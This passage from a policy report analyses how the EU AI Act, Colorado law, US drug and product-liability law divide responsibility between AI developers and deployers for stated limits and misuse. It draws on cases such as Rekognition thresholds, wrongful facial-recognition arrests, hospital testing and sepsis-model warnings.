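Once the employer becomes the provider, the assistant's developer stops being the provider of that specific system. Article 25(2) then requires the developer to cooperate closely with its successor. The July 2026 amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), specify what this help must include where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
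- known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing

The developer does not have to provide this help if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a ban therefore has all the duties of a provider but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them. This is fair to a developer that really doesn't want its system used for hiring, but it also gives every developer a reason to include the ban, because adding a sentence is easy and removes the duty to help.

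| What the employer does | Who is the provider | What the employer can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants with an assistant whose developer clearly forbids high-risk uses | The employer | Nothing under Article 25(2) |
| Ranks applicants with an assistant sold only for letters and emails, with no such ban | The employer | Documentation, known failures, access for testing |
| Ranks applicants with an assistant sold "for every team", with no exclusions | The developer, under the Commission's draft guidelines | Full instructions for use |
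| Uses an applicant-ranking tool to choose whom to dismiss | Probably still the developer | Instructions, which the employer has broken |

The draft guidelines would disregard a developer's ban on a use if the developer's marketing contradicts it. Article 25(2) does not specify whether such a ban still ends the developer's duty to cooperate. It should not end that duty, because a developer could then advertise a system for shortlisting CVs, ban that use, and refuse to answer questions about it.

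The employer might rely on Article 25(4) instead. It requires a high-risk system's provider and any company that supplies an AI system, model or component used in it to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. Article 25(4) has no exception for developers that forbid high-risk uses. The developer would reply that Article 25(2) deals specifically with its situation and exempts it. That seems the better reading, though the text doesn't settle it.

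Even a willing developer may not know enough. Schnurr's example is Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's GPT model, so the company that sells the assistant may lack full access to information about the model inside it. Schnurr also warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk customers at all if the duty to share information looks uncertain or excessive. (Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in the answer, are among the companies that supported the series in which the paper appeared.)

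### Fines, and guidelines that are still missing

According to the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It applies to a provider that neglects its duties, a deployer that breaches Article 26 and, since the amendments, a company that withholds the help or written agreement that Article 25 requires. For small and medium-sized companies the lower amount applies, so an employer with a turnover of €20 million risks at most €600,000.

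The applicant may complain to a market surveillance authority, and Article 86 entitles her to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, but the Act gives her no compensation. She would have to seek that under national discrimination law, which already applies to the employer. The Act's duties for hiring systems do not start until December 2027, according to the European Parliament timeline.

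By then, employers should have official guidance on when they become providers. In *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in September that the AI Office was planning separate guidance on duties along the value chain, the series of companies behind an AI product. In its May 2026 draft, the European Commission was still preparing those guidelines and promised more detail on each way a company can become a provider. The Commission also lists them in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, along with separate guidelines on substantial modification. The July amendments require guidelines on Article 26 as well, but set no deadline for either article. No final value-chain guidelines seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

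### Colorado divides the fault

Section 6-1-1707 of Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 applies to lawsuits under the state's anti-discrimination laws over decisions that a covered automated decision-making technology materially influenced. In these cases, "fault shall be allocated among deployers and developers based on their relative fault".

As a further protection, the developer is liable under the section only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". The deployer remains liable for its own acts, including uses that the developer never intended.

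Suppose a court awards an applicant $100,000. If the employer used a dedicated ranking tool as advertised, and the court finds the developer 40% at fault, the developer owes $40,000 and the employer $60,000. If the employer used the writing assistant, the developer owes nothing under this section and the employer presumably pays everything. The section does not make either company liable for the other's share, except where existing law already does. If the employer goes bankrupt, the applicant may therefore recover only the developer's share.

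A large developer might try to avoid its share of responsibility with a contract clause that makes the customer reimburse it for any discrimination claim. Colorado law makes such a clause "contrary to public policy and void" if it covers the developer's own acts or omissions. The same rule applies to clauses that protect the deployer. Developers and deployers may still buy insurance.

There is an exception for uses that the developer did not intend, document or market. For these uses, the developer may have the deployer cover its costs if it has complied with the documentation duties in section 6-1-1702. This gives the developer of a ranking tool a good reason to document it properly, because it can then protect itself against an employer that uses the tool for dismissals. The developer of the writing assistant has much less reason to do so. If it never sold its product for consequential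 decisions, it probably has no documentation duties and meets the condition automatically.

When a developer learns how customers are using its system, it takes on the documentation duties only if that use is consistent with "the intended and contracted uses". If it discovered that a thousand employers were ranking applicants with its writing assistant, it would not have to warn them.

In Colorado, a deployer becomes a developer only by deliberately changing the technology, and even then the act exempts systems that a company develops for its own use. An employer that merely chose the wrong tool therefore does not take on the developer's responsibilities, as it would in the EU. The employer would not have to test the assistant, but it would owe applicants the notices and human review described earlier if the assistant counts as covered ADMT.

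Under the act, complying with its rules also "is not a defense" to breaking other laws. Drug manufacturers argued a similar point before the US Supreme Court.

### Doctors may depart from the label, but manufacturers may not freely promote it

American drug law puts different limits on the doctor who chooses an unapproved use and the manufacturer that profits from it. The FDA regulates the manufacturer and leaves medical practice largely to the states. A doctor may therefore prescribe an approved drug off-label, and many do. If the patient is harmed and sues for malpractice, the question is whether a competent doctor would have prescribed the drug in those circumstances. Departing from the label can be evidence of carelessness but does not prove it.

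No federal statute expressly forbids off-label promotion. Prosecutors have usually argued that the promotion shows the manufacturer intends a new use, and that the drug is "misbranded" because its label lacks adequate directions for that use. Selling a misbranded drug is an offence. In 2004 Warner-Lambert, by then part of Pfizer, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $430 million over its promotion of gabapentin, an epilepsy drug that doctors prescribed mostly off-label.

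The ban on promoting unapproved uses has limits. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court overturned a sales representative's conviction because it punished truthful speech about a lawful use. FDA guidance from January 2025 also describes how companies may send doctors sound scientific information on unapproved uses.

Since 2021, the FDA's definition of intended use has stated that a manufacturer does not intend an unapproved use merely because it knows that doctors prescribe its drug for that use. The European Commission's draft is stricter on developers that market a system broadly and say nothing about high-risk uses. The FDA can be more lenient because a licensed doctor stands between the manufacturer and the patient, and the manufacturer must still warn of serious hazards it knows about. A writing assistant used in a personnel department has neither safeguard.

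### The learned intermediary

Under the learned intermediary rule, which most US states follow, the manufacturer of a prescription drug meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the prescribing doctor. The doctor knows the patient, can weigh the risks and decides what to pass on. If the warning was adequate and the doctor ignored it, the patient's claim is normally against the doctor.

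The rule protects only manufacturers that give doctors an adequate warning, so a manufacturer that hides a known danger can't blame doctors for failing to mention it. Courts have also made exceptions. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), New Jersey's highest court refused to apply the rule in full to a contraceptive that the manufacturer had advertised directly to patients, because such advertising undermines the idea that the doctor alone makes the choice.

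Developers of clinical AI will probably invoke this rule when a doctor relies on a faulty prediction. They have a reasonable case if they gave the doctor error rates for the relevant patients and time to consider them. A warning in a contract that only the hospital's purchasing department has read should not count. The argument is much weaker for hiring, because a recruiter reviewing 400 applications has neither a doctor's training nor a doctor's duty to the applicants.

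### *Wyeth v. Levine*: an approved label is not a shield

In 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine. To treat her nausea, a physician assistant injected Phenergan, a drug made by Wyeth, using a method called IV push. The drug entered an artery, gangrene followed, and Levine lost her right hand and then her forearm. The FDA-approved label warned of this danger but did not tell clinicians to avoid IV push, although a slower drip would have been much safer.

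Levine sued Wyeth for failing to give a stronger warning. Wyeth argued that federal approval of the label overrode state law, since it could not satisfy both the FDA and a Vermont jury. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected this argument 6–3. FDA rules allowed a manufacturer to strengthen a warning immediately and seek approval afterwards, so Wyeth could have satisfied both. The Court held that the manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times. Wyeth's defence would have succeeded only with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

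The clinician also erred by giving more than the recommended dose and continuing after Levine complained of pain. Wyeth argued that these errors broke the causal link between its label and the injury, but the jury disagreed. A user's departure from the instructions therefore did not clear the company that wrote them, because a better instruction might have prevented the harm.

The ruling in *Wyeth v. Levine* depends on the manufacturer's power to change the label. Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court protected makers of generic drugs from similar claims because they must copy the original label and can't strengthen it alone. By that logic, AI developers are closer to Wyeth, because they write their own instructions, can update them overnight, and mostly certify them without any regulator. A company that sells an assistant built on someone else's model is less able to know what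 to write, but it is still allowed to add a warning.

### The EU's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, even if they were not careless. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive will not help the rejected applicant because it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Its preamble states that discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves.

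Suppose another customer, a clinic, uses the same writing assistant to sort patients' messages by urgency. A man describes chest pain in clumsy sentences, the assistant places his message near the bottom, and he has a heart attack before anyone calls him.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, including its instructions, and the product's reasonably foreseeable use. According to the preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

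The developer would argue that nobody is entitled to expect safe triage from a tool for writing letters. That argument could well succeed if the instructions were clear and the assistant refused such requests. It is less convincing if the assistant readily sorted the messages and the developer knew that clinics used it this way. No court has yet decided such a case under the directive, so the boundary is uncertain.

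If the assistant is defective, the developer owes the patient full compensation even if the clinic was also careless, though the developer can then try to recover a share from the clinic under national law. The developer cannot use its terms of service to exclude this liability. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a developer that breaks a safety requirement meant to prevent such an injury may also face a presumption that its product was defective. Colorado's section on discrimination, by contrast, limits the developer's liability to its own share.

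### Failure to warn in US courts

American states have their own liability rules, but many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and lawyers. Under the *Restatement*, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and their absence makes the product unsafe. A narrow statement of purpose therefore doesn't by itself rule out liability for foreseeable risks. Like machinery law, the *Restatement* also puts safer design ahead of warnings. A warning that leaves much of a risk in place isn't enough if the manufacturer could reasonably have removed the risk with a safer design.

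Three cases suggest how courts may apply these ideas to AI.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the developer of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including the claim that the company failed to warn of the dangers. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether a warning would have been adequate.

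In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury in August 2025 held Tesla partly liable for a misuse that went against its manual but that its software permitted. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Florida had bent down for a dropped phone, and his car hit and killed a young woman. The manual told drivers to stay attentive and described the steering feature as meant for motorways, but the crash happened on an ordinary road that ended at a junction. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla could have stopped the system from running on such roads. The jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver and one-third on Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

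*Mobley v. Workday* is closest to the rejected applicant's case, though it concerns discrimination, not product liability. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software, and was rejected every time. In 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated part of the hiring decision to its software. In May 2025 she let his age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40, but she has not found that the software discriminated.

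The judge contrasted Workday's software with spreadsheets and email, which employers can use in hiring without delegating any decision to the companies that make them. The writing assistant falls between the two because it judged the applicants, but its developer never offered to do so. On this reasoning, the applicant would be safer suing the employer than the developer.

### What each rule rewards

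A developer can gain by describing a narrow purpose and ignoring how customers use the system. Suppose recruiters bring the developer of a writing assistant €2 million a year, and testing and documenting it for hiring would cost €1 million. By leaving hiring out of the stated purpose, the developer can keep the recruiters' revenue without spending the €1 million.

| The developer's choice | Income from recruiters | Cost of testing | What it keeps |
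|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes hiring and tests for it | €2 million | €1 million | €1 million |
| Forbids hiring but does nothing to stop it, and loses a quarter of this income | €1.5 million | None | €1.5 million |
| Forbids hiring and blocks it | None | None | Nothing |

If only the stated purpose counts, the second choice is the most profitable. Under a rule on foreseeable use, honest testing is more profitable than the second choice only if the expected liability is at least €500,000 a year higher for ignored misuse than for a tested tool. The temptation to promise everything is easier to deal with, because the promises are public.

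| Regime | Against a purpose that is too narrow | Against a purpose that is too broad |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Under the draft guidelines, disregards a ban that the marketing contradicts | Attaches the high-risk duties to every high-risk use that the developer promotes |
| Colorado | Counts advertising and configuration as well as the manual | Exposes the developer to a share of the fault for each use it markets |
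| US drug law | Requires warnings of known serious hazards, sometimes in unapproved uses too | Requires trials for each approved use and punishes promotion of others |
| EU product liability | Counts foreseeable use, including some misuse | Lets advertising raise the safety that people may expect |
| US failure to warn | Counts foreseeable risks | Requires warnings for the uses that the advertising makes foreseeable |

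Drug law restricts broad claims the most, since a manufacturer must prove that a drug works for each use before advertising it for that use. The AI Act comes second. It lets developers claim any lawful use, but they must test and document the system for the high-risk ones.

Product liability law works best against narrow statements of purpose, because the developer's own statement does not decide which uses count. But in the EU it covers injury and damage, which leaves out hiring, credit and most other decisions on the AI Act's high-risk list. For those decisions, the AI Act and Colorado's act let a developer shift responsibility to the employer by forbidding the use, as long as its marketing is consistent with the ban. Article 25 of the AI Act then requires the employer to meet a provider's obligations for a system it can't examine. An authority would also have to find out what a manager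 typed into a chat window, which an applicant will rarely be able to prove.

There is a case for leaving responsibility with the employer, who chose the use, because a developer can't test its product for everything a customer might type. If the law held developers fully responsible for every foreseeable use, they would probably make their systems refuse more requests and raise prices, including for customers who only want to write letters.

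That argument is much weaker once the developer knows how customers are using its system. A company that runs an assistant on its own servers can often see, at least in aggregate, that customers are using it to rank job applicants. Treating the company as the provider of a hiring system for that reason alone would go too far, but the law could fairly require it to warn those customers or block the requests. Neither Article 25 nor Colorado's section 6-1-1702 requires this of a developer that has clearly forbidden the use. The Commission could go some way towards such a requirement by saying in its guidelines that a developer has "clearly specified" a ban only if its product doesn't readily do what the ban forbids.

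## Do developers disclose limits, and do deployers respect them?

Most legal duties to state an AI system's limits are too new for their effects to be measured, but developers have published documentation for years, often by choice, and several teams have counted what it contains. There is less evidence on what deployers do with this information, and the clearest comes from police forces and hospitals.

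Suppose a recruiter rejects a suitable applicant because a ranking tool misread her scanned CV. The developer may never have disclosed that the tool misreads scans, or may have disclosed it in instructions that only the purchasing department received. Or the recruiter may have read the warning and relied on the ranking anyway. A law requiring fuller instructions would help the applicant only if the developer had left the warning out.

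### What the makers of large models publish

The best-known count is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers began in 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover how a company built its main model, how the model performs, and how people use it. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers collected public information on the other six. Two people scored each indicator independently, and the companies could then contest the results.

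The average score was about 41 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but some of the fall probably reflects a harder test, because the researchers had since added 55 indicators and made others stricter. Some companies did withdraw information. In 2024 Amazon said it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025 it said it does not publish its versioning rules for the newer Nova models. A company that builds a ranking tool on such a model would want to know those rules before promising employers stable results.

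According to the website of Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had a separate category for limitations, in which companies averaged 60%, close to the 62% for capabilities. The 2025 edition merges limitations into "risks", where the average was 32%, compared with 40% for capabilities. The individual indicators are more informative than these category averages.

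| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Permitted and prohibited uses | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| The risks it considered during development | 9 |
| Results of its own risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts with which others can repeat its risk tests | 1 |
| How far the training data overlaps with the capability tests | 0 |

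Every company tells customers what they may not do with the model, but few publish evidence of what it does badly. Wan and colleagues' plausible explanation is that good capability scores attract customers, while publishing risks may lead to lawsuits. A list of prohibited uses is easy to write and, as the rules on responsibility show, can shift liability to the customer. The last row also weakens the capability results, because a model can score well on questions it saw in training.

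A disclosure can earn a point on the index without being useful to a deployer. For the indicator on risk tests, IBM listed seven scores for one of its Granite models, including 0.85 for "discrimination", where higher is better. An employer can't tell from these scores whether the model would mark down applicants who write in a second language.

The index also measures only what companies publish. EU law lets a developer give documentation to its business customers in confidence, and such customers may learn more than the public does. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that also serve consumers, perhaps because business customers ask more questions. Signatories of the EU's code of practice scored 11 points higher than other companies, but the code appeared too late to have caused the difference. (Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index,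 also helped to write the code.)

Smaller developers show a similar pattern. Many publish their models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, with a model card for each one. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 of these cards. Developers filled in the section on training most often, in roughly three-quarters of cards, but filled in the section on limitations in only about one in six. The sections on evaluation and environmental impact were also mostly empty.

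*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) later checked 100 cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, roughly 60% mentioned uses outside the model's scope, and about 20% covered how to interpret the model. The two samples are too different to show whether developers improved, but in both, developers documented the engineering more often than the limits.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that system cards, the longer reports that large developers publish with a new model, often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail on how those evaluators tested the model. Deployers may therefore learn that a third party tested the model, but not whether the test resembled their own use.

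*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes software that would measure how completely developers report such tests. It covers only language models and can examine only published information, so it would miss the worst results if a company kept them private.

### Less is known about the agents built on these models

Many organisations now deploy agents, which are systems that use a model to plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a customer database. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of public information on each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. They asked the developers for corrections, but only four sent substantive comments.

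Information was hardest to find on safety, testing and social impact, where the researchers found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The share with nothing public was highest for agents that companies use to automate their own work, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card, and 25 had no published results from the developer's internal safety tests.

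University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes lead author Leon Staufer, who thinks many developers "tick the AI safety box" by documenting only the underlying model. This is a poor substitute for documenting the agent, because testing the model alone would not reveal some failures of an agent that runs on it. For example, a model may write a sensible email when a person asks for one, but the agent may email 400 applicants because it misunderstood an instruction in a file.

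Responsibility can then fall on the deployer, as it does with Breeze, a product from the business software company HubSpot that lets customers build agents by filling in templates. By default, customers must approve an agent's actions, but they can let agents run in the background without approval. HubSpot reports that an outside company tested Breeze's security, but gives neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot can't foresee every use and that customers can't inspect the model. Customers must still choose most of the guardrails, with little information about what could go wrong.

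### What manufacturers disclose about medical AI

Disclosure should be relatively good for medical devices, because the FDA reviews many of them before sale and publishes summaries of the evidence. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, searched 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six qualities, including fairness between patient groups, robustness to poor data, and performance at more than one hospital. They excluded 586 summaries that contained no relevant evidence, then found none in 128 of the remaining 519 they analysed.

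The paper reports that about a quarter of summaries had no evidence on any of the six qualities. Including the excluded summaries raises that share to 65% (714 of 1,105) and lowers the share with evidence on fairness from 25% to 12%.

Reporting also improved most on fairness. Among the 519 summaries, the share with evidence on fairness rose from 13% in 2021 to 34% in 2025. Over the same period, the share with evidence on how clinicians use the device fell from 36% to 16%, and the number of qualities covered did not clearly improve overall.

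Many summaries also lack basic test results. Among 1,012 summaries of AI devices that the FDA reviewed up to the end of 2024, nearly half reported no clinical study and over half gave no performance metric. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that fewer than a fifth of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 came with complete figures for sensitivity (the share of sick patients a device detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). Only 15.5% of the summaries gave the patients' race or ethnicity.

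A manufacturer may have tested its device even if the public summary reports little testing. The FDA may have seen unpublished results, and the label that comes with the device may contain more detail. Salih and colleagues acknowledge that they measured reporting, not the devices themselves. But a hospital comparing products before buying may have little information beyond the public summaries.

Manufacturers are much better at stating what a product is for than at disclosing its limits. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* examined the public documentation of 14 AI products for health care, and overall documentation scores ranged from 6% to 61%. All 14 products specified the input data and the predicted output, but only five disclosed where the training data came from. A hospital could find out what kind of scan to upload to each product, but for most of them it could not tell whether the training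 data came from patients like its own.

### The threshold that a sheriff's office did not use

Police use of facial recognition shows what can happen after a developer does state a limit. Amazon's Rekognition service scores how similar the faces in two photos are, and returns only the pairs that score above a threshold the customer sets. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

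In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photos of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. At the default confidence threshold of 80%, the software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. Amazon objected that 80% was suitable for recognising objects such as chairs, but not for identifying people. It first recommended a threshold of at least 95% for police use, then 99%.

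The threshold matters so much because a police search makes many comparisons at once:

expected false matches = photos in the database × false match rate

The ACLU made about 13.4 million comparisons. If each of the 28 members matched one wrong photo, the false match rate was about one in 480,000. Even at that rate, searching a database of 300,000 photos for someone who isn't in it would return 0.6 false matches on average. Results would probably be worse with blurred security camera images than with official portraits.

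The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, an early police customer, had about 300,000 photos in its database. In January 2019 it told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The Washington Post reported a few months later that deputies received five possible matches for every search, however weak, and did not see the confidence scores. Unless the database held several photos of the same person, at least four of the five matches were wrong.

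The office's defence was that its deputies treated the results as leads and compared the faces themselves. A person looking at five candidates may spot a culprit whom a 99% threshold would have hidden. This is a reasonable way to search for leads, but it makes the deputy the only safeguard. A deputy who can't see the scores doesn't know whether the first face is a near-certain match or a poor one that was the closest of 300,000.

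Amazon was also partly to blame. It recommended a threshold of 99% but set the default at 80%, and customers could ignore both. It could have blocked police from seeing results below the recommended threshold, rather than relying on them to follow its advice. Instead, it suspended police use of the service in June 2020 and extended the suspension indefinitely a year later.

### Arrests despite a printed notice

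Some police forces print the limits of facial recognition software on its results. In 2019 the Michigan State Police used the software to search for a man whom a security camera had filmed stealing watches from a Detroit shop. It suggested Robert Williams, and the report sent to the Detroit police carried a notice in bold capitals that it was "not a positive identification" and not probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

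Detroit police put Williams's photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. She picked Williams, who was not the thief. In January 2020 officers arrested him at home in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours.

The line-up added almost nothing to the match, though it let the police say that they hadn't relied on the match alone. The software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a person who knew only the video was likely to choose him too. Corroboration would have come from evidence that didn't depend on his face, such as his phone's location or his whereabouts that day. The notice stated that the police needed more evidence but didn't explain that a line-up of this kind wouldn't supply it.

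The Washington Post found similar conduct elsewhere in *Arrested by AI* (2025). Of the 23 police departments it examined with detailed enough records, 15 had arrested people based on software matches, without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of these departments had rules against doing so. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

Under official policy in St Louis County, Missouri, results "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". But a detective built a case against Christopher Gatlin on one result, and Gatlin spent more than 16 months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges.

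These cases show that a clear notice can fail, but not how often it does. Police departments rarely publish how many searches they run or how many of the arrests are correct, and the reporters could check only a small fraction of the country's departments. Officers who followed the rules may also have solved many crimes using the searches.

Some users probably never receive the warnings, even if their agency knows the tool's limits. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined seven law enforcement agencies that used outside facial recognition services. All seven began using the services without requiring training in the technology, and their staff ran about 60,000 searches while no training was required.

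### Do hospitals test models on their own patients?

A prediction model that works at one hospital can fail at another, so it makes sense for hospitals to test it locally. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Paige Nong and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, mostly from the supplier of their health record software. Of these users, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

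Other surveys give different figures. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of the field, cites a survey in which 71% of the hospitals that had adopted AI assessed its accuracy and 57% assessed bias. In another, 47% of hospitals made no accuracy assessment and 51% had no procedure for assessing bias. The surveys differ in whom they asked and what they counted as an assessment. A hospital that checked one model once might answer yes, so the share that tests every model is probably lower than any of these surveys suggests.

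A large minority of hospitals rely on the developer's results, and some may lack the staff to test a model themselves. To test a sepsis alert, a hospital needs people who can extract past records, establish which patients had sepsis and compare them with the alerts. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or built their own models. An instruction to "validate the model on your own patients" may therefore be sound but useless to a small rural hospital. The developer could make local testing achievable by supplying a tool that runs the test on the hospital's records, though a hospital with only a few sepsis cases a month would still get an uncertain result.

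Testing for bias is less common than testing for accuracy in every survey, even though it needs much of the same data. One reason may be that a hospital needs more patients to measure errors for each group. Another may be that a hospital that finds a problem then has to act on it.

### Does stating a model's accuracy change how people use it?

In experiments, people respond to a stated accuracy figure, at least at first. Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked volunteers to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their partners again. Each volunteer made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and could then switch to it. The researchers varied the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy volunteers observed. Both affected how often volunteers switched, and the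 effect of the stated accuracy depended on the observed accuracy.

Judging a tool by experience can help or mislead a deployer. A nurse who sees a sepsis alert fail repeatedly should trust it less than its stated accuracy would justify. But a recruiter rarely learns of a ranking tool's mistakes, so experience will make the tool look better than it is, and the recruiter has to rely more on the stated accuracy.

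A high accuracy figure can also improve decisions simply by persuading people to defer to the model. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task that most people do badly. People did better when they saw the model's verdicts, and better still when the researchers also told them that the model performed well. Deferring helps as long as the model is better than the person, but the person can't use the figure to identify which verdicts are wrong.

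The ranking tool's invented 96% has the same problem. A recruiter who knows only that 96% of the low marks are right has a good reason to stop reading and no way to tell which marks are wrong. The breakdown by group is more useful because it shows that 33 of the 80 suitable applicants marked low wrote in a second language. A recruiter with time for only some of the files would probably do best to start with those of second-language writers.

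A confidence score for each prediction might help more than one overall figure. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, 2020), volunteers guessed whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a model. When they could see how confident the model was in each prediction, they followed it more where it was confident and less where it wasn't. But their final decisions did not become more accurate, because people who doubted the model often had no better basis for a guess.

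Stating a limit therefore works best when the user can do something about it. A recruiter can read a CV themselves, so it is worth flagging any CV for which the tool's result is uncertain. A deputy comparing two blurred faces may have no better information than the software, and should look for other evidence. The experiments were also short, and the volunteers had little at stake. A recruiter with 400 CVs and a deadline may give the figure less attention.

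### Finding out which failure occurred

After a mistake, a deployer or regulator can usually find out how the warning failed, and should do so before choosing a remedy.

| What went wrong | Where to look | What might prevent it | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer never stated the limit | Instructions and test records | A duty to test and to state what remains untested | Training the deployer's staff |
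| The limit never reached the user | The user's screen and training records | Showing the limit beside each result | A fuller manual for the purchasing department |
| The user knew the limit and ignored it | Logs, internal rules and interviews | Software that blocks the step, checks by a second person, penalties | Printing the same warning in larger type |

The categories can overlap. In Washington County, the sheriff's office knew of Amazon's threshold and chose not to use it. Its deputies couldn't see the scores, so training alone would not have enabled them to apply the threshold. Similarly, an employer could read that recruiters need three minutes for each low-marked file but give them only one. The recruiters would appear to be ignoring the instructions, but the employer would be at fault.

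Ignored warnings are the hardest to remedy because the people ignoring them already have the information. Doctors kept prescribing cisapride to the wrong patients after a boxed warning, and workers bypass guards that slow them down. Detroit eventually tried a stronger remedy when it settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one. Officers must first find independent evidence. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to audit past cases in which they had used it to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Unlike the notice on the Michigan report, these terms specify which evidence is not enough and allow someone outside the police to check compliance.

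## How precise must a stated limit be?

Under Detroit's settlement, a face match and a line-up that followed it aren't enough for an arrest. An officer can see from the case file whether there is any other evidence. This suggests that a stated limit of an AI system is precise enough if the deployer can tell from information it has whether the limit applies, and knows what to do if it does.

A precisely stated limit can still be useless if the user can't tell when it applies. The current version of Epic's sepsis model scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied it at four American health systems and concluded that it is probably better at predicting sepsis that starts outside the hospital than sepsis that starts on a ward. A nurse can't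 use that as a warning, because nobody knows in advance where a patient's sepsis will start. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found that the scores separated patients with sepsis from other patients best in the emergency department, less well on wards and worst in intensive care. A nurse could apply a warning not to rely on a low score in intensive care, because the nurse knows which unit a patient is in.

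### One warning at four levels

Scores from a patient's first hour vary too much, so Epic also advises hospitals to disregard them unless the result of a complete blood count, a routine test, is available. A developer could state this limit in the four ways below. The wording is invented, but the percentages come from Wong and colleagues.

| Level | Wording | What a hospital can decide |
|---|---|---|
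| General caution | "Scores may be less reliable when data is missing." | Nothing, since some data is missing for every patient |
| Named condition | "First-hour scores are unreliable without a complete blood count." | Which scores to distrust |
| Measured effect | "At four health systems, 10% to 30% of patients with sepsis had no reliable score before it began, for this reason." | Whether to speed up blood tests, keep another screening method or reject the model |
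| Instruction to act | "Hide these scores. Until the blood count is back, screen the patient with your usual checklist." | What a nurse does at three in the morning |

The second version passes the first half of the test, because the patient's record shows the time of arrival and any blood results. A nurse needs only the fourth, but managers need the third, because if they don't know an instruction's purpose, they may drop it when the ward is short of staff. A hospital with a slow laboratory should expect to be closer to 30% than 10%.

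### What Epic reported and what Michigan measured

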